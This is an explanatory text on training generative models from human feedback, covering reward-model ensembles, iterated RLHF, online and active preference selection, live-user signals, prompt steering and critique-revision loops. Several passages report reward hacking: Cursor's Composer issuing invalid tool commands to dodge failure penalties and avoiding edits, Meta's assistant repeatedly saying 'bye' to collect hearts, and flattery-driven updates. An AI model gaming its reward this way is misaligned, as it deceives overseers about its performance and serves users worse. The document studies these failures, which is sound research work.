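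Suppose four of the five models score an answer at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6, while all five score a second answer at 1.5. Ranking by the mean puts the first answer ahead, 2 to 1.5, although only one model scores it highly. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second answer ahead, 1.5 to 1. A third method penalises disagreement by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of 0.5, the first answer's score drops to 0 and the second's stays at 1.5.

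The difference mattered when Coste and colleagues made 25% of the labels wrong, roughly the rate at which human raters disagree. With best-of-N selection, averaging still led to overoptimisation, while the two cautious methods avoided it. All three improved final quality by up to about 75% over a single reward model. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which significantly reduced quality.

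Wolf and colleagues instead combined reward models from different rounds. They tried averaging the scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. None of these methods clearly improved on using the latest reward model alone. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging and taking the lowest score both improved a good deal, and by the fourth round they came close to pooling the judgements. Pooling is simpler, though training the reward model takes more computation with every round.

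#### Where to start the generator

Continuing from the latest generator was the worst choice in these experiments, even though that generator had already improved. Generators trained this way overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then their outputs had also become less varied, which leaves training with fewer alternatives to choose from. Even if a new reward model scores a bad habit correctly, training may not remove the habit if the generator almost never produces anything else.

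Restarting from the original generator in each round and training it with the improved reward model gave the best results. The record of judgements carries over between rounds, including judgements of earlier outputs that exploited a flaw in the scoring. Restarting probably also explains why old judgements stay useful, because the generator first produces outputs like those that evaluators judged in the first round and only later moves on to more extreme ones.

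Restarting the generator each round discards what the previous one had learned. As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues started some generators from a mixture of the previous round's weights before and after training. These generators improved steadily, especially with the larger reward models, but did not match the restarted ones within four rounds. Mixing the weights also did not fix runs that had badly overoptimised.

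With the best combination of methods, gains levelled off after about three rounds. This resembles the diminishing returns that Gao and colleagues predicted, but their formula assumes that the generator keeps moving further from its starting point, as it did with the method that failed here. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method. Even when the reward model and the gold model had similar average scores, the distributions of their scores diverged again as the generator moved far from the original.

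### When the evaluators are wrong

These studies treat the simulated evaluator's preferences as correct by definition. If the seven-billion-parameter model favored flattering responses, each new reward model would match that bias more closely, and Wolf and colleagues would have counted the shrinking gap as a success. Their experiment shows that repeated rounds can correct a reward model's mistakes about what evaluators prefer, but it can't show whether they correct mistakes in the evaluators' judgment.

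Gao and colleagues make the same point about their own study. Their example of the problem it leaves out is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Ensembles don't help with this either. If all five reward models learned from evaluators who believed the hand was holding the ball, even the lowest of the five scores will be too high.

Repeated rounds of feedback might correct some of the evaluators' errors of judgement, when training makes the results extreme enough for people to notice. For example, evaluators who mildly prefer longer summaries will probably object to one of 300 words, and the next reward model can learn from the objection. But evaluators will keep approving confident falsehoods in every round if they can't tell them from facts. People may also get used to a model's style and stop objecting to it, whereas a simulated evaluator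 applies the same standard throughout.

### Repeated rounds in large models

By the time of these experiments, companies had been running such loops for years. *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's chat model as the result of several months of repeated reward modelling and RLHF. Early on, Meta found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those annotators wrote by hand, and concluded that annotators could spend more of their effort comparing answers and less writing them. It also found that data from different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different models, a difference that more rounds with the same vendor would not reveal.

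Judgements go out of date in video generation too. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most existing preference data came from early models, whose clips were short, low in resolution and full of visual errors. These judgements no longer matched what users wanted from newer models, so the researchers hired professional annotators to compare clips from current ones. A reward model trained on the old data may be good at spotting a distorted hand but struggle to choose between two clips in which the hands look right.

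ByteDance alternated between training its video generator and its reward models over several rounds. According to the company's report, *Seedance 1.0* (2025), annotators compared videos from different stages of the generator's development, and three reward models covered basic quality, motion and aesthetics. The report says that alternating was more stable than updating the reward models continuously and raised the limit of what RLHF could achieve, but it gives no results for individual rounds. In June 2025 the finished system ranked first on a public leaderboard for generating video from text, 61 Elo points ahead of Google's Veo 3, which corresponds to winning about 59% of comparisons between the two. The ranking doesn't show how much the repeated rounds contributed, since the generator's data and architecture were also new.

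The most detailed figures come from another Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, the team collected conversations with the current version, had annotators compare possible replies, trained new reward models and used them to train the next version. As in Wolf and colleagues' best method, the team pooled the judgements from all cycles, and the paper describes the chat model's training as starting from the Llama 3.1 checkpoint.

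Four batches of judgements from late 2024 show how quickly a reward model became outdated. The table gives the share of annotators' choices that each model predicted correctly, where 50% is chance. Each model was trained on all batches up to its date.

| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
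| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

These annotators judged replies in recorded conversations. When they chatted with the model themselves, the September reward model's accuracy on the later batches was between 50.0% and 51.3%, no better than guessing. The changing generator is probably only part of the reason, because the users, their topics and the product's features also changed over those months. A developer who had kept using the September reward model would soon have been training on scores that had little to do with annotators' current choices. Retraining restored accuracy on new batches without reducing it on old ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this partly to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent.

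The reward models also overestimated each version's progress. Before the public launch, human evaluators preferred new versions to their predecessors between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while the reward models estimated between 53.6% and 57.6%. The small gains added up, and in comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of human votes for Meta's model rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh.

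After the launch in July 2024, Meta tested each version for a week on randomly chosen users. It measured how many people engaged with the characters (breadth) and how much those people used them (depth). Seven of the eight new versions improved on the one before. The eleventh version, for example, raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

The twelfth version is a clear case of overoptimisation in a deployed product. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest figure of any version, but breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. The team now treats a large gap between the two as a warning and tries to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%. These limits are rules of thumb from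 a handful of releases, but with them the next three versions improved engagement again.

The outside check that exposed the twelfth version measured engagement, not quality. If users spend more time with a character that flatters them, the flattery will look like an improvement in a week-long test. Repeated rounds can also weaken abilities that the feedback doesn't cover. On a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, the seventh version scored 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. That drop may matter little for a chat character, but the annotators' votes on engaging replies would not have revealed it.

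A loop's errors can also come from outside the reward model. The team tried to reduce emoji use by removing emojis from replies before the reward model scored the replies. The average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, apparently because the generator was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The team had to clean the training prompts as well.

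Recent prompts also worked better. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on two sets of prompts, one from conversations with the latest version and the other from conversations with earlier versions. In a test with users, the model trained on the recent prompts achieved 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other.

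## Continuous updating and the choice of what to evaluate

Meta's team spent about a month on each of its 15 versions. Other loops change the generator every few hours, or after every few dozen judgements, and some also select which outputs people see. Developers hope to learn more from each judgement this way, since people's time is often the scarcest resource.

### Offline, periodic and online feedback

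With offline feedback, evaluators judge only outputs from the starting generator, and developers collect all the judgements before training begins. Periodic feedback repeats this in large rounds, as in iterated RLHF, and each round uses outputs from the generator trained in the previous round. With online feedback, evaluators judge a small batch of outputs from the current generator, training adjusts the weights slightly, and the next batch comes from the updated generator.

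Feedback is online only if some of the judged outputs come from a generator that the feedback has already changed. A developer who adjusts a generator every minute using last year's comparisons is therefore still using offline feedback. Feedback from real users can also be offline. The method in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) learns from users' conversations with chatbots, but the experiments used a fixed collection of them. The researchers expect major further gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations, which they did not test.

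### Why current outputs are worth more

Suppose a summariser invents a quotation in one summary in 200 before training, and in one in five after some training, because the reward model gives quotations high scores. Of the 2,000 summaries in a thousand pairwise comparisons, about 10 will contain an invented quotation if they come from the starting summariser, and about 400 if they come from the current one. Only the second set gives the reward model much chance to learn that evaluators object to invented quotations.

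The advantage of fresh comparisons doesn't depend on a better training method. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) ran DPO on both old and fresh comparisons, so that only the data differed, and the fresh data still gave better results. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers a theory of why the gains compound. If the batches are large enough, each update moves the generator closer to the target generator. Its next outputs then cover more of what the target would produce, which makes the next update more accurate.

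Training on comparisons of a model's own outputs does not always work best. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models either on comparisons of their own outputs or on comparisons from an existing dataset, with the same automated evaluator labelling both. Llama-3's win rate against a set of reference answers rose by 9.5 percentage points with its own outputs and by 3.1 with the existing ones. Zephyr's rose by 5.6 points with its own outputs and by 12.7 with the existing ones. After one round of training on the existing dataset, however, Zephyr also improved more with its own outputs. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, did better with the existing data every time.

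Sun and colleagues suggest that a generator first needs variety and only later benefits from refining its own best outputs. This seems plausible, because an evaluator comparing two bad answers can say only which is less bad. Judgements of current outputs are therefore more useful once the generator sometimes produces an answer worth imitating.

### Asking where the estimates disagree

Active selection means choosing what evaluators see based on what the reward model has not yet learned. Developers can identify these gaps by training an ensemble of reward models and looking at where their estimates differ.

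Suppose four estimates predict how likely evaluators are to prefer the first summary in each of three pairs:

| Pair | Four predictions | Average | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear or muddled | 75%, 72%, 74%, 71% | 73% | 0.00025 |
| Formal or chatty | 90%, 80%, 20%, 10% | 50% | 0.125 |
| Nearly identical | 52%, 49%, 51%, 48% | 50% | 0.00025 |

The formal and chatty summaries are the most useful pair to ask about. If an evaluator picks the formal one, the two estimates that predicted this become more credible. Weighting each estimate by the probability it gave to the actual choice raises the average predicted probability of that choice from 50% to about 75%. A judgement on either of the other pairs would barely change anything, because all the estimates would have predicted it about equally well. A developer who looked only at the average would think the second and third pairs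 were equally uncertain. Statisticians call the uncertainty about the second pair epistemic, because more data can resolve it, and the uncertainty about the third aleatoric, because the outcome itself is close to a coin toss.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) looks for near-ties rather than selecting by disagreement, on the grounds that the most ambiguous pairs are informative. This may help separate outputs with similar scores, but it could also send evaluators many pairs like the nearly identical summaries.

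Some uncertainties are more worth resolving than others. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider a generator that can give one good answer or either of two poor ones. One existing method encourages the generator to produce the poor answers more often because it is uncertain how they compare with the good one. Evaluators then see the two poor answers side by side and don't compare either with the good answer, which is the comparison that would resolve the uncertainty. Li and Yan proved that this has at least a 16% chance of happening and can last a long time, more than 11,000 rounds if the largest possible reward is ten times β. They propose drawing one answer from the current generator and the other from its predecessor.

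### A tenfold saving in judgements

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind combined online feedback with active selection. Their generator was a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, trained on example answers but not with RLHF. They split 200,000 training prompts into batches of 64. For each prompt, the generator wrote two or more answers, and a simulated evaluator chose between two of them. This evaluator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. It chose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

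The team compared four algorithms, with reward models and generators of about the same size:

- Offline RLHF collected all the choices on the starting generator's answers, then trained the reward model and the generator.
- Periodic RLHF did the same in rounds of 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. It retrained both models from their starting weights each time, using all the choices so far.
- Online RLHF adjusted both models after every batch. The generator wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the simulated evaluator saw two of them, picked at random.
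- Information-directed exploration worked like online RLHF, except that it selected the pair on which its reward estimates disagreed most.

Online training had a known problem. The generator improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or training more slowly avoided the collapse but gave up some performance. The team's solution was a small change to the training signal. When the program compares an answer y with another answer y′, it raises or lowers the probability of y with a strength of

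P(y preferred to y′) − 1/2 + ε,

where P is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive number that they call an affirmative nudge. If the reward model gives the better answer a 70% chance of winning, the signals without the nudge are +0.2 for that answer and −0.2 for the other. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15. A plausible reason why this helps is that pushing down a poor answer doesn't control where its probability goes, and some of it may go to nonsense. The nudge slightly favours whatever the generator already writes. A separate KL penalty also held the generator close to a running average of its recent weights.

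To measure disagreement, the team added 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each network has a part with fixed random weights and a part that learns from the choices. The learning parts can compensate for the random ones on familiar kinds of answers, so the 100 estimates agree there but keep their random differences on unfamiliar answers. The simulated evaluator saw whichever of the 120 possible pairs of sixteen answers had the highest variance in predicted preference.

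One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." If pairs had been selected at random, evaluators would often have compared two answers that mean the same thing.

The experiment measured how often the simulated evaluator preferred the trained generator to the starting one on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration matched what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. This measured tenfold gain comes from online updating, the nudge and active selection together. It counts only judgements, not the computation needed to write and compare the extra answers.

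The paper's other headline figure, a thousandfold gain, is an extrapolation. The team fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates w after n choices, with separate constants a and b for each algorithm. Extending the curves suggests that a million choices with the new method would match a billion with offline RLHF. A billion is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the study. The projection is also very sensitive to b. Working back from the paper's round numbers, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230-fold. That would still be impressive, but nobody has yet trained with enough choices to tell these cases apart.

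A more serious limit is that all the feedback came from one fixed reward model. Its choices were noisy, but the noise followed exactly the formula the learning algorithm assumed. The tenfold gain therefore doesn't show how well the method would work with evaluators who tire, disagree with one another or change their minds. Drift in their standards could be a particular problem for online feedback. If approval falls while the generator is changing every few minutes, the outputs may have got worse or the standards may have changed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Showing evaluators some of the same old pairs every week would be one way to tell the difference.

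### When the evaluators are unsure too

Reward estimates tend to differ on unusual or technical outputs, which people also often find hard to judge. Suppose one pair in ten concerns drug interactions, and the estimates differ mainly on those pairs. Evaluators judge ordinary pairs correctly 90% of the time but drug-interaction pairs only 40% of the time, because the wrong answers sound more confident. With random selection, 15% of the labels will be wrong. If active selection takes 60% of its pairs from the drug-interaction group, 40% of the labels will be wrong.

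With random selection, the reward model wouldn't learn the truth about drug interactions either. But active selection would use most of the budget to train it on the error, which could spread to other topics. Once the estimates all share the same error, they will agree with each other, so the selection method will stop requesting evaluations on drug interactions.

Even evaluators who are guessing rather than misled would waste much of the budget. A judgement with a 90% chance of being right carries about 0.53 bits of information, and one with a 55% chance carries about 0.007 bits. It would take more than 70 judgements at 55% to provide as much information as one at 90%.

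*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) tries to avoid such pairs. Each estimate in its ensemble votes for the best of 20 answers to a prompt. If the votes are split, the prompt goes to the evaluator. Otherwise, the ensemble labels a pair itself. These synthetic labels train only the generator, so the ensemble doesn't learn from its own predictions. A filter also discards pairs for which most of the estimates' predictions are close to 50%, roughly between 29% and 71%. In the example above, it would remove the nearly identical summaries and keep the formal and chatty ones.

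With a version of Llama 3, this method scored 44.4% on a standard test of answer quality after 18,300 judgements, compared with 40.5% for online DPO after 38,400. A smaller Llama model did worse in all three runs when Singhal and colleagues chose the same share of prompts for the evaluator at random. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing the right prompts, and the filter added only a little. But the evaluator was again a reward model, this time one with no randomness. The filter also uses only the ensemble's predictions, so it would miss a pair on which the estimates firmly disagree and a person would be guessing.

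Results with human labels are less encouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection on crowd workers' judgements of simulated control tasks. On two tasks, active selection did so much worse than random selection that it lowered the overall average. The researchers suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a single reward model could not represent.

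*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) studied the labeling of emotions in text. Selecting examples by disagreement led to final accuracies of 8%, 20% and 30% in three runs, while random selection stayed at about 45%. Selecting by the model's total uncertainty worked about as well as random selection, so the low accuracies may be partly due to how the researchers measured disagreement. Both results are consistent with the concern about unreliable evaluators, but neither shows that they were the cause.

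Active selection can also fail to help when the judge is a machine. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that it had no consistent advantage over random pairs in online DPO with models of up to seven billion parameters, although each cycle of active selection took about 20 times as long. They think a modern generator's outputs are varied enough for a random sample to be informative. However, their method was quite different from Google DeepMind's. It picked the prompts with the most unpredictable answers and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, which are not necessarily the pairs on which several estimates disagree. It did help one small model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

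Another option is to choose the evaluator as well as the pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes models that give each evaluator a reliability k. The chance that an evaluator prefers A is then σ(k × (r(A) − r(B))), where σ is the logistic function and r is the quality score. If A is better by one point, an evaluator with k = 3 will choose it 95% of the time and one with k = 0.2 only 55% of the time. Difficult pairs can then go to an expert, such as a pharmacist, and easy ones to anybody. Estimating k carries the same risk as screening evaluators for agreement, because careful evaluators who disagree with the majority will look unreliable.

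Repeated judgements help most with testing. At Meta, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample of user conversations. Reward models trained on a single random label per pair did about as well as those trained only on unanimous ones. But single labels were too noisy to measure progress. When tested on single labels, one reward model's accuracy appeared to rise from 59.0% to 60.2% with training. When tested on unanimous labels, the same model's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. A developer with a limited budget might therefore buy one label per pair for training and several per pair for testing.

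### Learning from live users

Companies with a popular product can replace paid evaluators with their users, who judge outputs by using them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published two unusually detailed accounts of how it does this. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the tab key or ignores it and keeps typing.

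Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how these reactions become a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and making none otherwise. The update requires suggestions from the model being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next step. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

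The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but users were interrupted less often. The account mentions no exploitation of the reward. For short edits, a tab press is a fairly good sign that the user wanted the suggestion, though it doesn't show that the code was correct.

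Heart emojis are harder to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the hearts that people can attach to replies from Meta's AI assistant. Only about one reply in 1,000 receives one. The team trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, using a million replies, including 100,000 with hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts given by users. The team then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. This was a single round of training on recorded reactions, so the feedback was offline even though it came from live users.

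| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, about 280 more hearts per million replies. The 9.7% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

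The last column shows how the generator exploited the signal. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so the generator learned to say goodbye. At the higher weight on hearts, it sometimes did so several times in a row to a user who was still typing. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The reward model also scored appropriate refusals too low, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. Han and colleagues used the separate safety reward to counter this, and preferred the lower weight on hearts as the better compromise.

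Nie and colleagues were more cautious with Meta's chat characters. They tried five signals from users, including hearts and written comments, and found most of them too noisy. They kept only thumbs-up ratings and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used these only to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. Annotators' choices remained the main reward in reinforcement learning, where the team also used a form of active selection, favouring prompts on which the generator's replies scored poorly or varied widely in score.

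Cursor's second account, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, covers Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In a cycle of about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and runs a set of tests before releasing the new version. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but a loop that runs several times a day can accumulate many of them.

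Composer also learned to exploit its reward in two ways. The training program discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

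Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are more likely in a live loop but also less likely to go unnoticed, because users with work to do will complain. If the reward truly captures what users want, they write, each exploit amounts to a bug report. This argument is convincing for broken commands, which annoy people immediately. It is less convincing for behaviour that users enjoy, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Users who like being flattered have no reason to complain, and a faster loop will give them more flattery sooner.

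## Steering outputs without changing the model's weights

Steering changes a generator's outputs without changing its weights. For example, somebody who wants a less formal email can change the prompt. This is much faster than training a new model. Cursor's fastest loop takes at least an hour and a half to turn programmers' reactions into a new model, which then goes to every user.

| | Steering | Retraining |
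| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Usually the next output | Hours to months |
| How to undo it | Delete the instruction or stored note | Restore earlier weights or train again |
| Whom it affects | Usually one user or project | Usually everyone who uses the model |
| How long it lasts | One session, or as long as the system keeps the note | Until developers replace the model |

There are exceptions on both sides. A company can steer every conversation at once by adding a line to its chatbot's standing instructions. *PersonaEdit* (2026) personalises a model by editing its weights, which is retraining even if only one user gets the edited version.

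### Searching with a user's choices

The simplest way to steer is to rewrite the prompt by hand. Xie and Chen, in *Enhancing AI Image-Generation*, asked 11 people to reproduce 12 artworks by improving machine-written captions, which then served as prompts. For nine of the 12, most raters thought the improved caption gave the closer match. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 7% of the time.

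To improve an image by rewriting the prompt, a user has to describe what is wrong with it. People can often see which of two images is closer to what they want without being able to describe the difference, so preference-guided search uses their choices instead. After each choice, a program fits a model of the user's taste to all the choices so far and uses it to propose the next pair.

With images, the search can vary the generator's latent vector, the list of numbers it turns into a picture, instead of the prompt. *Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search* (2019) describes a generator of this kind, where changing the numbers changes the picture while the generator stays fixed. *SwipeGANSpace* (2024) uses a generator with 512 such numbers, far too many to explore by asking a person to choose between pictures, so it searches only the combinations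 that change the picture most.

The usual method for this is preferential Bayesian optimisation. It typically models the user's taste with a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings have similar scores and gives each setting a predicted score and an uncertainty. The user's choices update these predictions through a formula such as Bradley–Terry. The program then looks for the setting with the highest expected improvement, the average amount by which its score would beat the current best, counting any shortfall as zero.

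In a simplified, hypothetical example, a user wants a picture of a harbour, and one coordinate controls the warmth of the light from 0 to 100. The user's favourite is one of five settings, all equally likely at first, and the score drops by one point for every 25 units away from the favourite.

The program shows settings 25 and 75, and the user picks 75. Under Bradley–Terry, a user whose favourite is 75 would do this 88% of the time, and one whose favourite is 25 only 12% of the time. The program multiplies each setting's 20% by the probability that a user with that favourite would pick 75, then rescales the results to total 100%, which gives the second row below. It next pairs 75 with the most probable alternative, 100, and then with 50. The user picks 75 both times.

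| Choice | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 75 over 25 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| 75 over 100 | 6% | 6% | 26% | 45% | 17% |
| 75 over 50 | 3% | 3% | 12% | 60% | 22% |

Three clicks have tripled the probability that setting 75 is the user's favourite. The other settings keep some probability, so the program can still recover from a mistaken click. It has never shown setting 0 to the user.

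Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, tested a version of this with real users. Each user had a target image and a starting image that resembled it. In each of 50 rounds, the user saw four images and picked one or more that were closest to the target. If f is the hidden score, the probability of picking image w is exp(f(w)) divided by the sum of exp(f) over all four images, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. The program varied the images by shifting, rotating and bending features inside the generator, which meant adjusting far fewer numbers than changing the image directly.

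Thirty other people then judged which methods had come closest to the target. The user-guided search had a win rate of 70.8%, compared with 31.8% when an automated measure of visual difference replaced the user, even though this measure was calculated directly from the target. The user-guided images were closer to the target even on that measure, with an average difference of 0.55 compared with 0.59. The difference was 0.68 when users saw two images per round instead of four, and 0.64 when they saw ten, perhaps because they found it hard to choose reliably among so many.

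On general measures of image appeal, the results were comparable to those of models that others had trained on more than 55,000 image pairs. But these 50 rounds produced one picture for one person, whereas a trained model improves images for everybody. The search also stalled when all four options seemed equally good or bad. The users were trying to match a fixed image, but someone working from imagination may change their mind.

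Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, apply the same approach to prompts. The user supplies a few examples of a task, and ChatGPT turns them into a pool of candidate instructions. Each round then has four steps:

1. Train a small neural network on the choices so far to predict a score for every instruction.
2. Select the instruction with the highest predicted score.
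3. Select a second one with the highest value of predicted score + ν × uncertainty, where the uncertainty is greater for instructions unlike those already tried.
4. Show the user the generator's answers to both and record which is better.

The method trains only the network that selects the instructions. The generator's weights stay the same, so this is still steering.

On average over 30 tasks, the method found better instructions than three alternatives, including random search. In one task, the generator had to name the larger of two animals. The first instruction, to choose the second animal in each pair, scored 30%. The best instruction scored 55% after 60 rounds and 100% after 120. Results got worse when ν was set to zero, so that the program never explored.

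A program simulated all the human choices in these experiments from each instruction's accuracy, using a formula under which a perfect instruction beats a useless one only 73% of the time. Real users can probably recognise a correct answer more reliably than that and might need fewer rounds, but few would answer 120 questions to improve one prompt.

### Critique and revision

In a critique-and-revision loop, the evaluator says what is wrong with an output instead of choosing between outputs, the generator rewrites it, and the evaluator reviews the new version. This can fail because the critique is wrong or incomplete, or because the generator doesn't follow it.

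Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, isolated the second problem by giving models perfect critiques. An automated, rule-based checker listed every remaining fault in a draft, for example that it had 112 words and needed 100. The model had up to eight attempts to fix the draft. The tasks required an exact word count, particular words in particular places, or a combination of rules about sentences. The researchers tested 19 models on 480 cases of each type.

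Average success rates ranged from 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size alone did not explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, while Qwen3 32B, which is four times larger, succeeded 56.0% of the time. First-draft quality did not explain them either. On word-count tasks starting from Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%. One model typically left the word count unchanged when the checker's requested change was anywhere from 10 fewer words to 20 more.

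Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, repeated an earlier draft exactly. Jiang and colleagues took 203 runs in which two models had started to repeat themselves and deleted the earlier conversation, keeping only the current draft and critique. The share of runs that produced something new in the next step rose by 42 percentage points for one model and 49 for the other, but final success rates were only 21.7% and 8.3%. With other models and tasks, deleting the conversation sometimes made repetition worse.

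The strongest models almost always follow an exact correction on tasks like these. When their revisions fail, the cause is more likely to be the critique, because few human editors list every fault or say exactly how much to cut. If a weaker model returns the same draft, that is a sign that the evaluator should edit the text directly or switch models.

Critiques of films can't be exact in this way. *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality* (Savytski, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a revision loop for video. The creator writes a script and divides it into eight-second clips. One model draws still images for the beginning and end of each clip, and another generates the motion between them. Language models simulating viewers then criticise the result. The researchers based each simulated viewer on 30 comments by a YouTube user,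 and the simulated film critics on published reviews. A program ranks the complaints, the creator decides what to change, and another program rewrites the prompts.

High-school students with no filmmaking experience used the system to make a ten-minute film about an AI assistant that takes control of humanity. They approved every regeneration and could ignore the simulated critics. When one critic complained of generic science-fiction imagery, the students changed the setting and composition of the climactic scene. At a screening at a local high school, 20 viewers rated the film 4.1 out of five on average, compared with 2.4 for an unrevised version.

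That is a large improvement, but it combines the effects of the students' decisions, the simulated critics and having more attempts. The small audience of students, parents and teachers may also have wanted the students to succeed. A separate test without a person in charge suggests what the students contributed. In one-minute videos, 50 simulated viewers correctly pointed out faults such as a man using his phone's flashlight in a brightly lit station. The automatic revisions removed many of these faults but also introduced new ones. Savytski and colleagues concluded that such feedback mainly fixes local and technical problems and works better as advice to a creator.

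### Turning edits into written preferences

A search or revision normally helps with only one piece of work, so the user has to start again with the next. A system with a memory can save the user's feedback and apply it to later work. For example, *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an email assistant that compares its draft with the user's edited version. If the user changes "Best regards," to "Thanks," the assistant records the change and its context.

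Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tested a method called CIPHER, which works as follows:

1. Given a new document, find the most similar earlier ones and the preferences stored with them.
2. Have a language model combine these preferences into one short description.
3. Add the description to the prompt and generate a draft.
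4. Let the user edit the draft.
5. If the edit is substantial, have the language model write a new preference that would explain it. Otherwise, store the description that worked.

The team tested CIPHER on 200 documents for each of two tasks, summarizing and writing emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user's preferred style depended on the kind of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a playful story for news. When the system had no memory, the user had to change about 48,300 tokens (words or parts of words) in the summaries and 31,100 in the emails. The best versions of CIPHER reduced these totals to 33,000 and 8,400, or by about 32% and 73%.

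Matching preferences to documents was essential. Two simpler methods that learned one general preference for all documents increased the editing of summaries by 20% and 35% compared with no memory, apparently because a draft based on a wrong guess takes more work to correct than a neutral one.

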